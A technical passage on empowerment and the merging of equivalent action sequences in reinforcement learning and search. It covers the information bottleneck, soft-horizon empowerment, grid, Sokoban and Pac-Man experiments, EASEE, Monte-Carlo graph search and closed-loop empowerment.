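The second stage uses a general method for summarising one variable while preserving its information about another. What the summary should keep depends on the choice of that other variable. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of recorded speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, but it would be a poor summary for identifying the speaker.

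For an agent, the variable to summarise is the action sequence $A$, the one that matters is the final sensor reading $S$, and the summary is the group $G$. The method looks for the assignment $p(g|a)$ that minimises

$$I(G;A) - \beta\, I(G;S)$$

The first term is small when knowing the group reveals little about which sequence the agent chose. The second rewards groups that reveal a lot about the reading, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off. At $\beta = 0$ all sequences go into one group, and as $\beta$ grows the groups become more detailed. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) notes that any $\beta$ up to 1 permits a solution that preserves no information, because a group can't reveal more about the reading than it does about the sequence. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv used $\beta = 3$ in their 2014 follow-up, *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*.

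Tishby and colleagues prove that the best assignment satisfies

$$p(g|a) = \frac{p(g)}{Z(a)}\,2^{-\beta D(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,p(\cdot|g))}$$

where $p(s|g)$ is the group's average outcome distribution and $Z(a)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A sequence is most likely to join a group whose average is close to its own row. The method doesn't assume that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the right measure of closeness. The divergence follows from the trade-off.

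Equivalent sequences have the same row, so they get the same assignment and the method doesn't split exact classes. The algorithm starts with random assignments, then alternates between updating the group averages and reassigning the sequences. Different starts can lead to different answers, so Anthony and colleagues (2014) ran it 200 times for each problem and kept the best result.

In a deterministic world, adjusting $\beta$ doesn't produce coarser groups, so only the limit on the number of groups forces the agent to merge sequences with different end states. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that when the input determines the outcome, giving each outcome its own group is optimal for every $\beta$ above 1 (they use the inverse of $\beta$). This holds approximately when the input nearly determines the outcome.

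That limit doesn't determine which end states go together. In a deterministic world, the group carries as much information about the sequence as about the end state, so the quantity to minimise is $(1-\beta)\,I(G;S)$. With $\beta$ above 1, the best groupings are those that carry the most information about the end state. All end states are equally likely at capacity, so any grouping that divides them as evenly as possible is optimal. There are 2,627,625 ways to divide 16 end states into four groups of four, and they all score the same, whether or not the cells in a group are near each other.

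### From 4,096 sequences to four

The 2009 experiments used a grid with walls. The agent could move north, south, east or west but couldn't choose to stay put, and it sensed only its position. Three moves gave 64 possible sequences, which led to 16 end states. When limited to 16 sequences, the agent kept one for each end state, so it still had its full 4 bits of empowerment.

Anthony and colleagues then lowered the limit to 12 sequences, or 3.58 bits. The agent dropped the four end states reached by the most sequences. On an open grid, which also has 16 end states after three moves, these would be the cells next to the start. Nine sequences lead to each of these cells. For example, "north, east, west" leads to the cell to the north.

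Six moves give 4,096 possible sequences, and the limit was four. The result was typically a "skeleton" of paths leading away from the start, very often including one through a doorway. In the 2009 examples, each of the four end states had only one sequence leading to it. For comparison, 400 six-step sequences on an open grid return the agent to its starting cell.

### Noise pushes the end points apart

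Another experiment placed the agent among four rooms, with four steps and a limit of four sequences. The agent didn't always keep one sequence leading into each room, because nothing made it treat two cells in the same room as more alike than two cells in different rooms.

The experimenters then replaced each move with a random one 5% of the time. In the two examples they show, the end points were farther apart, with one route through each door. With noise, an agent aiming for one cell sometimes ends up in a nearby one, so the outcome distributions for nearby cells overlap and the bottleneck can group them by location. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, compares this to choosing signals for a noisy line, where making them as different as possible helps keep an error from turning one into another.

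Some of the sequences also included an apparently wasted move, in which the agent pushed against the frame while standing in a doorway. This push is useful because it goes wrong only 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.75% for a normal move (the thesis prints 3.25%, apparently by mistake). For any move, a quarter of the random replacements match the intended one. When the agent pushes against one side of the frame, a replacement push against the other side also leaves it where it is.

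Anthony and colleagues show these results as pictures of a few runs, which they say they selected at random. They don't report how often noise led to one route per room, or test other noise levels.

### Why rare end states survive

The agent's preference for end states that only one sequence reaches doesn't follow from capacity. In a deterministic world, capacity is achieved when every reachable end state has the same total probability. Any four of them would give the agent 2 bits, whether one sequence or 400 led to each.

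The preference must come from a later stage of the method. One version of the 2009 paper keeps the most typical sequence in each group, meaning the one with the highest $p(g|a)$. That can't explain it, because sequences usually belong entirely to one group, so all the members tie. The version reprinted in Anthony's thesis also considers how much each sequence contributes to the mutual information:

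$$I(a;S) = p(a)\sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)}$$

When the distribution over sequences achieves the capacity $C$, the sum equals $C$ for every sequence with nonzero probability, so ranking these sequences by contribution is the same as ranking them by probability.

Capacity leaves open how equivalent sequences share their probability, but the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm splits it equally from a uniform start. On an open grid with three moves, this gives:

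| End cell | Number of cells | Sequences to each cell | Contribution of each sequence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the start | 4 | 9 | 0.028 |
| Three steps away, with a turn | 8 | 3 | 0.083 |
| Three steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

A sequence to a straight-line cell contributes nine times as much as a sequence to a cell next to the start only because it has no equivalents, so the cell's contribution isn't divided among several sequences. When Ji and colleagues prove the formula for deterministic worlds, they instead choose one sequence for each reachable state and give all the chosen sequences equal probability, which also achieves capacity. Each chosen sequence then contributes 0.25 bits, so the preference for sequences to the straight-line cells disappears.

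Adding a redundant button shows how arbitrary the preference is. Suppose the agent gets two identical "north" buttons. Eight sequences now lead to the cell three steps north instead of one, and each contributes 0.031 bits instead of 0.25. The agent can reach the same cells as before, but if it had room in memory for only one of two cells, it would now drop this one in favor of a cell that three sequences reach.

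Anthony and colleagues (2014) explain that equivalent sequences waste bandwidth, so the agent should eliminate them first. That is a good reason to keep only one sequence per end state, but not to drop an end state that many sequences lead to. They acknowledge that the preference for end states with few sequences comes from choosing sequences by contribution and "may or may not be desirable". This preference would help an agent that otherwise moves at random, because the agent would often reach the cells next to the start anyway and would gain more by remembering how to get to cells it would rarely reach by chance.

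Even the contribution rule doesn't fully explain the run with 12 sequences, because it only compares sequences within a group. With 16 equally likely end states and 12 groups, the best groupings have eight groups with one end state and four groups with two. The agent drops all four of the most redundant end states only if each shares a group with a different one of the other 12. Random pairing would produce this less than 1% of the time. Either something in the algorithm, perhaps the random start, made those pairs more likely, or the published example was unusual.

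### Building 15-step sequences

Because the agent keeps so few sequences, it can use them as starting points for longer ones. In one 2009 run, the agent examined all 1,024 five-step sequences and kept 16. It extended each of these by every possible five-step sequence, which gave 16,384 ten-step sequences, and again kept 16. Another round took it to 15 steps. In total it examined

$$1{,}024 + 16{,}384 + 16{,}384 = 33{,}792$$

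sequences, compared with $4^{15}$, or about 1.07 billion, for a full search. The final 16 included the farthest cell in each of the four directions and more than half of the eight other far corner points that the experimenters had picked out.

Most of this saving doesn't require a limit as strict as 16. On an open grid, an agent that merged equivalent sequences after every step would examine only 4,960 sequences over 15 steps and keep a route to each of the 256 reachable cells. Merging exact equivalents early takes less computation here than merging sequences with different outcomes every five steps. It is also safer, because merging different outcomes can discard a sequence the agent needs later. The 2014 paper uses the one-step method to build its initial list, with as many groups as there are reachable states. A strict limit is more useful when noise or hidden variables leave few sequences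 exactly equivalent.

The 15-step run also revealed a weakness, in that several of the 16 sequences took different routes to neighbouring cells. Anthony wanted the kept sequences to have high "collective empowerment", an informal term for the range of states the agent could go on to reach from all their end points together. Two neighbouring end points share much of that range, so keeping both adds little to it.

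### Similar futures

What the bottleneck needed was a way to recognise that two end states are close without adding noise to the world. Anthony and colleagues found one by looking further ahead. After each $n$-step sequence $a$, they consider every possible continuation $w$ of $m$ more steps and average the results. With $c$ actions available at each step, the new row for $a$ is

$$p(s_{n+m}|a) = \frac{1}{c^m}\sum_w p(s_{n+m}|aw)$$

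This is the distribution of places the agent would reach if it carried out $a$ and then acted at random for $m$ steps. *Strategic affinity* is the overlap between two of these distributions. The paper calls the whole method *soft-horizon empowerment*, because the agent looks ahead precisely for $n$ steps and then more vaguely for another $m$.

In an open grid with $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, "north, east" and "east, east" end in diagonally adjacent cells. Each cell has four neighbours and they share two, so the overlap is 50%. "North, south" returns the agent to its starting cell, which shares one neighbour with the end cell of "east, east", so the overlap is 25%. "East, east" and "west, west" have no overlap. Without the extra step, all three pairs would look equally different.

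Averaging over random continuations makes the similarity depend on redundant actions, though. A second "north" action would shift every distribution northwards and could change the overlaps without letting the agent do anything new.

Because similarity isn't transitive, the groups also depend on the clustering rule. "North, north" and "east, east" each overlap by 50% with "north, east", but they don't overlap with each other at all. If a 50% overlap with any member were enough to join a group, all nine end cells would form one group. If every pair in a group had to overlap by at least 50%, there would be at least five groups.

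The bottleneck compares each sequence with a group's average instead of using either rule, and the user decides how many groups there are. Anthony and colleagues don't offer a way to choose that number and doubt that there is usually a correct one. They suggest that k-means clustering might find "natural" strategies, but k-means also needs the number of groups in advance. Anthony later defined strategic affinity more broadly, as any pairwise distance based on how much two sequences' possible futures overlap. A programmer could then combine the measure with other clustering methods or adapt it to a particular game.

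### Choosing a sequence from each group

Soft-horizon empowerment chooses a group's representative by how much control it is likely to leave the agent. To score a sequence $a$, the program finds the capacity-achieving distribution over all $(n+m)$-step sequences and adds up the contributions of those that begin with $a$. The sequence with the highest score represents its group, with scores weighted by $p(g|a)$ if membership is uncertain. A sequence that leads into a dead end tends to score badly because its continuations reach few different states.

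This version removes the preference for unique end states only for the first $n$ steps, although Anthony and colleagues say that the preference disappears. It is absent at first because the program starts with one sequence per end state. It returns at the longer horizon because sequences that reach the same final state still share that state's probability, so a sequence scores well if it leads to final states that few others reach.

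One of the paper's tests seems to show this effect. An agent stands on a wall between two rooms and can step down into either, but it can't climb back. It plans two steps and looks two more steps ahead. It will then be able to reach nine states (3.17 bits) whether it stays on the wall or moves two cells into a room. In 1,000 runs, the agent never stayed on the wall; it moved two cells east in 51.8% of runs and two cells west in the other 48.2%. In the thesis, Anthony calls the choice to leave the wall an artefact of how the method forecasts empowerment.

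The test was mainly a comparison with mobility. The experimenters changed the eastern room so that, in half of the runs, every direction key moved the agent in a different direction from usual. The agent couldn't know in advance which kind of run it was in, so it couldn't predict where its moves in that room would lead, though it could still make as many different ones. The soft-horizon program went west in all 1,000 runs. A program that maximised expected mobility chose sequences that led into the western room 39% of the time, up only slightly from 33%.

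### Boxes

The clearest tests of grouping are two puzzles based on *Sokoban*, a game in which the player pushes boxes but can't pull them. The experimenters removed the target positions, so there was no goal. The sensor registered the full state of the game, including the boxes.

In the simpler puzzle, a box blocked a doorway. The agent could take four steps, which gives 256 possible sequences, and it could keep two of them. When it looked three steps further ahead, it usually kept one sequence that pushed the box to one side of the door and another that pushed it into the doorway. These two outcomes accounted for 95.3% of the sequences it kept over 1,000 runs. The program put pushing the box left and pushing it right in the same group, which matches how a person might describe the options.

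That result depended on the horizon. When the agent looked five steps further ahead, outcomes in which it stood next to the box without moving it made up 92.7% of the total. This left it free to push the box either way later. From there it could reach 38 states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the door. The program still grouped the two ways of clearing the door together, but it chose a different representative.

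The harder puzzle has three boxes, each in its own small room, where a wrong push can trap a box permanently. The agent had 14 steps, could keep four sequences, and looked five steps further ahead. Of the roughly 268 million possible sequences, only 13 fully retrieve a box.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully retrieved | 81% | 43% | 69% |
| Fully retrieved or one step short | 93% | 53% | 82% |

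These figures are percentages of 100 runs, and a box counts as retrieved if any of the four sequences retrieved it. The agent retrieved all three boxes in 35% of runs and at least two in 58%. Together with the table, this implies that it retrieved at least one box in every run. "Fully retrieved" means something weaker for box 2, because 14 steps aren't enough to get it through the doorway.

Only 13 of the 268 million sequences were useful, and exact equivalence did most of the narrowing, because the 268 million sequences lead to only 229 states, an average of more than a million per state. Grouping and scoring then had to reduce these 229 candidates to four. Even if all 13 useful sequences ended in different states, picking four of the 229 states at random would retrieve a box in only about 21% of runs. The method did much better, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement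 came from grouping and how much from scoring.

### Ghosts and bets

The agents in the other two games kept only one sequence, so all the sequences belonged to one group. The results therefore test the forecast of future empowerment, not the clustering.

One game is a simplified *Pac-Man* with a maze, three ghosts and no pills. The ghosts take the shortest path to the player but avoid following each other, which makes them more dangerous than in the original. A player who is caught can never move again and so has no empowerment. The player has a model of how the ghosts move. The experimenters tried plans of one to four steps with zero to four steps of extra look-ahead, and ran 100 games for each combination from each of three starting positions.

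Without extra look-ahead, planning more steps made no difference to survival, because the program valued a final state in which the player was dead as much as any other. One step of look-ahead improved the results, and each further step improved them again. In the detailed results for one starting position, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive for long, and the benefits levelled off at longer horizons.

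The player also learned to wait for a ghost to come right up behind it and then stay just ahead, a tactic gamers call kiting. A ghost in that position is completely predictable, which increases the player's control. It also gives the player a reliable way to die, which Anthony and colleagues note is also an option when calculating empowerment.

The other game is the *Gambler's Problem*. A gambler repeatedly bets some or all of a balance until it reaches a target or runs out. Each bet wins the amount staked with probability 0.4 and loses it otherwise. Since each bet is more likely to lose than win, the gambler should avoid long games. One optimal strategy is "bold play", which means betting the whole balance, or just the amount needed to reach the target if that is less.

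Anthony set the target at 16 and let the program choose one bet for each balance from 1 to 15. When it looked two bets past the one it was choosing, 9 of the 15 choices were optimal. When it looked three bets past, all 15 matched bold play. The choices were the same in each of 100 runs.

Anthony did build a goal into this game, though, by adding a "paradise" state in which every bet wins. The gambler enters it by reaching the target of 16. Paradise has high empowerment because the gambler can predict the result of every bet and has more money to bet with. The result shows that a designer can express a goal by making the desired state more controllable than the others, but the program didn't find the goal of reaching 16 on its own.

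The running time of soft-horizon empowerment grows exponentially with $m$. The method also needs a model of the game from the start, including how the ghosts behave. Later methods avoid listing sequences by learning skills that respond to what the agent senses.

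## Experiments with search and exploration that merge equivalent sequences

Experiments in search and in *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, test merging more cleanly than the Sokoban puzzles do. These experiments compare an agent that merges equivalent sequences with one that doesn't.

Most of these agents pursue a reward or explore, and most merge sequences that lead to the same full state. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how much work merging saves than about whether an agent should seek empowerment.

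### Exploring with a designer's equivalences

Besides proving that equivalences from every state can be joined end to end, Johnstone and colleagues built an exploration method on them, called EASEE. A designer first lists some equivalences, such as "left, right" and "right, left". A program then builds a graph of what the agent can do in the next $d$ steps, with one node per class, and removes any move that leads back to an earlier node. Finally, a convex optimisation finds the action probabilities that maximise

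$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{t=1}^{d} H(p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution over nodes after $t$ steps. This spreads the agent as evenly as possible over the nodes at every step. The program does all this once, before learning starts, and building the graph takes a few seconds on a laptop. Whenever the learning agent would otherwise explore with a random action, it uses these probabilities instead.

An agent that makes two moves on an open grid, choosing among the four directions at random each time, returns to its starting cell 25% of the time and reaches any particular cell two steps away in a straight line only 6.25% of the time. If the program uses the rules that all moves commute and opposite moves cancel, it can give each of the eight possible end cells other than the start a 12.5% chance. The agent makes its first move at random, then repeats it half the time, turns left a quarter of the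 time, and turns right a quarter of the time.

The main exploration test used a 100 × 100 grid. The agent started in the middle and made 100 moves before each reset. Over 100 resets with a depth of six, it visited more distinct states than an agent moving at random:

| Equivalences supplied | States visited, compared with random moves |
|---|---|
| Left and right commute | 10% more |
| All moves commute | 60% more |
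| All moves commute and opposite moves cancel | About three times as many |

With a depth of four, EASEE visited more states in 100 episodes than random exploration did in 1,000.

Johnstone and colleagues then added EASEE to agents that were learning tasks. In *DoorKey*, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. They supplied equivalences for turning on the spot, and also treated picking up the key or opening the door twice as the same as doing it once. With EASEE at a depth of six, the agent learned better than with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state.

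In *Catcher*, a paddle moves left or right to catch a ball that takes 30 steps to fall. The only equivalence used was that left and right commute, and the graph covered all 30 steps. A paddle that moves at random ends more than 10 blocks from its starting point only about 4% of the time. Spreading the paddle evenly over the 31 possible end positions raises this to 65%, so the agent gets far more practice at catching distant balls. For both *Catcher* and the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken must cross a busy road before it gets any reward, the comparison was with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the values of actions.

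The results for these three tasks are learning curves, not tables of scores. Johnstone and colleagues describe the improvements in two other Atari games as less pronounced. With a depth of four and 10 random seeds, the gain was slight in *Boxing* and marginal in *Carnival*. *Carnival* had only one supplied equivalence, so the exploration probabilities stayed close to uniform. In *Boxing*, the designers treated "up-right" as equivalent to "up, right", which is only roughly true.

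If EASEE optimised only the last step in a deterministic world, the agent would follow a distribution that achieves the channel capacity that defines empowerment, apart from the backtracking sequences that the program removes. Johnstone and colleagues found in simple tests that changing the step weights hardly affected behaviour.

But the agent can't use EASEE to find where it has more empowerment. The designer's equivalences are supposed to hold from every state, so the graph has the same number of nodes wherever the agent is. EASEE also needs a deterministic world, or at least one where different nodes lead to separate outcomes. Otherwise, spreading exploration over the nodes may not spread it over the states.

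### Learning which actions are redundant

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) had the agent learn the equivalences itself. They wanted to correct a weakness in soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. If many actions have the same effect, random actions don't lead to varied results.

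Their alternative is a bonus for varied next states. For action $a$, this bonus has two parts:

$$-\sum_s p(s|a)\log_2 p(s) = H(S|a) + D(p(\cdot|a)\,\|\,p)$$

The first is noise that the agent can't control, so Baram and colleagues leave it out. The second is the divergence used in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and its average over the agent's choices is the mutual information between the action and the next state. The agent therefore pursues something close to one-step empowerment alongside its reward, although they present the method as a way to remove redundancy.

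Baram and colleagues train a neural network to predict which action led from one state to the next. When two actions always have the same result, the network can't predict which one the agent took, which shows that the actions are equivalent. Computing the bonus directly would instead require a model that predicts the result of each action.

The first test used a grid with four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and had 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. It had one action each for up, down and left, but $n$ identical actions for right. With 35 copies, an agent that chooses actions uniformly moves right 92% of the time and left less than 3% of the time. As $n$ grew, SAC stayed near the start and stopped reaching the goal, while the corrected agent still reached it.

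The Atari tests added every sequence of two actions to the agent's options, which raised the number of choices from 4 to 16 in *Breakout* and from 6 to 36 in *DemonAttack*, *AirRaid* and *NameThisGame*. *Seaquest* kept its original 18 actions, which already included redundant ones. In several games, an ordinary DQN gained nothing from the two-step sequences, while the version that accounted for redundancy did better, sometimes by a wide margin. In simulated robots, the SAC version helped when rewards were sparse but made little difference when they were frequent.

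The Atari version pools experience instead of giving a bonus. When the agent sees a transition, it also records that transition for every other action to which the network assigns a high enough probability of being the cause. This is reasonable in a deterministic game but could go wrong in a noisy one. For example, if the agent presses the faulty lamp button half the time, about one in ten "lit" readings come from waiting. With a 5% threshold, the agent would record every "lit" reading under both actions and would never learn which to prefer.

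Redundant actions are common in standard benchmarks, even when nobody has added duplicates. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) tested for them in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. It copied 400 states from each game, tried all 15 actions from each state, and compared the images and rewards over that step and the next four, in which the agent did nothing. The 15 actions formed as few as 4 classes in *Fruitbot* and as many as 11 in *Starpilot*. Because the agent always did nothing after the first action, the test could have missed differences that only a later action would reveal.

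More recent methods suppress or group redundant actions during learning. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates each action's causal effect at every step and steers exploration away from redundant actions. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025) deals with macro-actions, which are fixed sequences used as single actions. They shorten a task but add choices at each step, which can make exploration harder. The method penalises large differences in estimated value between similar macro-actions, so experience with one also updates the others.

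### Tree search for empowerment

In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues tested agents that seek empowerment. In a deterministic world, the agent compares the states it could reach with its next action by counting the distinct sensor readings it could produce from each. Trying every action sequence soon becomes too slow, and a random sample can miss rare but important sequences.

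Salge and colleagues adapted *Monte-Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures and spends more simulations on promising branches. They treated a branch as promising if it had produced many distinct readings per visit. They also tried three additions, alone and together. One favours branches that produce readings their neighbours haven't, another counts readings along the way as well as at the end, and the third tries every possible last action.

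The method was tested in 1,000 random worlds of 7 × 7 × 7 blocks, where some blocks were deadly lava. The agent had 12 actions, including moving, picking up blocks and placing them, but sensed only its position. An exhaustive search took 22,621 calls to the world model. This matches the size of a tree four actions deep, so the search probably evaluated each next state over three further steps, although the paper calls the measure four-step empowerment.

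With the smallest budgets, the basic methods picked a best action about 25% of the time, no better than chance. At intermediate budgets, tree search beat random sampling, especially when it tried every possible final action in a sequence. Random sampling became more competitive as the budget approached that of exhaustive search.

The difference was larger in a world with a bottleneck. The agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. There are about 62 billion sequences of ten actions, and the agent could make at most 10,000 model calls. Over 100 runs, tree search with all three additions moved towards the bridge 52% of the time, compared with 2% for random sampling. If only one of the 12 actions led towards the bridge, a blind choice would have succeeded about 8% of the time. A small sample may therefore be worse than choosing blindly, because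 the bridge seems to offer few options unless a sampled sequence crosses it.

This experiment tests how efficiently an agent can find empowered states, not whether those states help with anything else. The method merges sequences only when it counts their final readings, so the tree keeps separate nodes for sequences that lead to the same full state, such as waiting and trying to destroy a block the agent isn't carrying. Merging those nodes early could have saved more calls.

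### Graph search that merges states

An ordinary search tree contains a separate copy of a state for every path that leads to it. Leurent and Maillard (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, keep one node per state, so information gathered after reaching a state by one path can be used when another path leads there. The program stores a lower and an upper limit on the reward obtainable from each state. It explores the option with the highest upper limit, then recommends the action with the highest lower limit.

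They prove a bound for deterministic worlds. After $n$ model calls, the value lost by following the recommendation shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-\log(1/\gamma)/\log\kappa}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on a reward one step later and $\kappa$ is the effective number of branches per step that the search can't rule out. The value of $\kappa$ for the graph is never larger than for the tree, and it can be much smaller. In a three-state example with $K$ actions, $\kappa$ is $K-1$ for the tree but 1 for the graph.

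In the first experiment, an agent on a grid started at (0, 0), with rewards only near a goal at (10, 10). Tree search and graph search each had 5,460 model calls, exactly enough to try every sequence of up to six moves. The nearest cell with any reward is 14 moves away. A full tree of that depth would need about 358 million calls, but trying each move once from every cell within 13 steps takes 1,460 calls. So the tree search stayed near the start, while the graph search spread out evenly, found the goal and then kept returning to it.

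The second experiment was a sailing problem with randomly changing wind and eight directions. Over 500 simulations, Leurent and Maillard measured how quickly the lost value fell as the number of calls grew. This gave an effective branching factor of about 1.2 for a version of graph search adapted to noise and about 3.6 for four methods that don't merge states. If those trends continued, halving the loss would take ten times as many calls for graph search and about 34 million times as many for the other methods. The proof doesn't cover noisy worlds, though, and the graph method differed from the others in how it chose what to explore.

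### Noise and the number of steps left

Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, compared different kinds of merging in five noisy tasks. One method merges nothing, another merges visits to the same state after the same number of steps, and a third merges all visits to a state regardless of when they happen. The average rewards over 1,000 runs, with 128 simulations before each action, were:

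| Task | No merging | Same state and step | Same state at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing slippery ice | 0.012 | 0.314 | 0.208 |
| Collecting passengers | 1.58 | 4.54 | 1.45 |
| Swimming up three rivers | 2.67 | 5.87 | 6.99 |
| Keeping 20 computers running | 9.48 | 10.16 | 10.66 |
| Finding a goal in four rooms | 0.281 | 0.521 | 0.484 |

Merging by state and step beat no merging in every task. Tran and colleagues tuned each method separately, so some of the gain may come from different settings. In the computer task the settings were nearly the same, and merging by state and step still raised the average reward from 14.8 to 17.2 with 2,048 simulations. Leurent and Maillard's method scored only 8.6 there, so merging doesn't make up for a search rule poorly suited to the task.

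Merging states regardless of the step can mix different values. If a goal is three moves away, the agent can reach it with ten moves left but not with two, and a single node would average the two cases. This averaging may explain the poor result in the passenger task, although Tran and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They prove that merging by both state and step avoids this bias. Merging this way also fits the definition of empowerment, which compares sequences of equal length.

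In the four-room task with 2,048 simulations, merging by state and step cut the average number of stored nodes from 1,972 to 81 but increased the time per decision by 15.5%. The search ran the same number of simulations with or without merging, so merging improved the decisions but did not speed them up. In the computer task, which has over a million possible states, merging removed only 12% of the nodes.

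### Deciding what counts as the same

Graph search has since spread to problems where steps taken in many different orders build the same object. *FluxDisco* (2026) uses it to search for equations, and *RL4RLA* (2026) uses it to discover algorithms, merging partial programs that match once code with no effect is removed. In these cases, a program can check whether two results are the same by comparing them directly.

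Checking equivalence is harder when part of the state is hidden. *Aristotle* (2025), a system that proves theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, merges proof states with the same goals, assumptions and variable names. Some proof steps also use global information that this comparison leaves out, so the same step can behave differently in two merged states. Its developers say they can work around this in practice. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) handles hidden states by merging nodes where the agent has similar beliefs about the world.

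*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups states by the outcomes of a fixed set of action sequences. In a small test world, 5,460 sequences of up to six actions distinguished 370 groups of states, and longer sequences distinguished no more. Sequences of length three distinguished only 217, so a test that uses short sequences can miss many differences between states.

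*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) deals with software agents that call other programs, and relies mainly on experts to identify which sequences are equivalent. For example, two operations that only read data can usually run in either order. As with EASEE, the savings depend on someone knowing the domain.

Merging also requires a rule for combining scores. *WebOperator* (2025), a web-browsing agent, adds the scores of equivalent actions, so two that score 0.4 each outrank a different action that scores 0.5. This makes sense if each score is a share of the probability that an action is right. If each score estimates how much reward the action would bring, the merged action should still score only 0.4, and adding the scores makes the agent choose the worse option because it appears twice.

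## Feedback, continuous worlds and learned skills

The equivalence classes described so far contain action sequences that the agent fixes in advance. In a noisy world, considering only these sequences can leave out most of the agent's control, because an agent that observes the results of its actions can correct failures as they occur.

### A button that works half the time

Suppose the lamp starts dark. Waiting doesn't change it, and each press has a 50% chance of switching it between dark and lit. After one press the two states are equally likely, and they stay equally likely whatever the agent does next, unless it looks at the lamp. All sequences with at least one press therefore form one class, and the sequence of only waits forms the other. Over ten steps there are 1,024 sequences but only two classes, so empowerment is 0.32 bits, the same as over one step.

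An agent that can see the lamp can do much better by pressing until it lights and then waiting, because this strategy fails only if every press fails.

| Steps | Best chance of "lit" with a fixed sequence | Empowerment with fixed sequences | Best chance of "lit" when reacting | Empowerment when reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 50% | 0.32 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 75% | 0.56 bits |
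| 3 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 87.5% | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 96.9% | 0.90 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 99.9% | 0.99 bits |

A *closed-loop plan* specifies an action for each reading the agent might get along the way. Like sequences, plans have outcome distributions, so they fall into equivalence classes. Over two steps there are eight plans, because there are two options for the first action and two for the second after each of the two possible readings. Two plans never light the lamp, one lights it 25% of the time, four 50%, and one 75%. The four fixed sequences are the plans in which the second action is the same whatever the reading.

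Letting the agent react to what it senses can't lower empowerment, because the closed-loop plans include every fixed sequence. In a deterministic world with a known starting point, reacting doesn't let the agent reach any new final readings, because it can already predict everything it will sense on the way. The number of closed-loop plans also grows so quickly that listing them soon becomes impossible. Over five steps, the lamp has 32 fixed sequences but more than two billion closed-loop plans.

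### Directed information

When actions respond to readings, mutual information no longer measures influence. Suppose a sensor shows the result of a new coin toss at each step, and the agent's second action copies the first reading. The mutual information between the two actions and the two readings is then 1 bit, although the agent has no effect on the coin.

*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, corrects this:

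$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1})$$

Here $A_{1:t}$ means the first $t$ actions. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next reading, beyond what the earlier readings reveal. In the coin example every term is zero. Directed information never exceeds mutual information, and the two are equal when the agent gets no feedback.

Capdepuy used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information the agent can achieve when each action may depend on all earlier actions and readings. Klyubin had already found an equivalent formula without knowing of Massey's work. Capdepuy also distinguished context, such as seeing the hidden switch before choosing a button, from feedback, such as seeing whether the first press worked.

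The sum above counts the whole record of readings, which shows at which steps the lamp changed. Each step is therefore a separate use of the same 0.32-bit channel, and five steps give 1.61 bits whether or not the agent reacts. Capdepuy cites the general result that feedback doesn't increase the capacity of a channel without memory. Feedback helped in the earlier calculation because only the final reading counted, so the agent could correct a failure before that reading. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that closed-loop empowerment over the full record is at least as large as either the open-loop value or the value for the final state alone.

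Feedback can also help with the full record when a wrong action removes later options. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world of this kind. A narrow, safe corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it stays for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so without observations the agent soon loses track of which colour it is on.

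Exact calculations for one to six steps showed that open-loop empowerment in the square was low and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent that sought it would stay in the corridor. With feedback, the agent can always choose a safe action, and it learned to reach different parts of the square. Gregor and colleagues say that closed-loop empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps. That is how the number of reachable cells grows, so empowerment in bits would grow only as the logarithm of that number.

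They also compared learned open-loop and closed-loop behaviour in ordinary grids where random pushes disturbed the agent after every step:

| Grid | Steps | Effective number of states, open loop | Effective number of states, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

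These numbers come from trained agents, so some of the gap may reflect how well each one learned. Even so, Gregor and colleagues conclude that open-loop sequences shouldn't be used even to measure empowerment. Most earlier work had used them, as Salge and colleagues noted in 2013. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) reported in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* that a version of empowerment that accounts for feedback makes agents more robust to noise.

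### When every outcome is different

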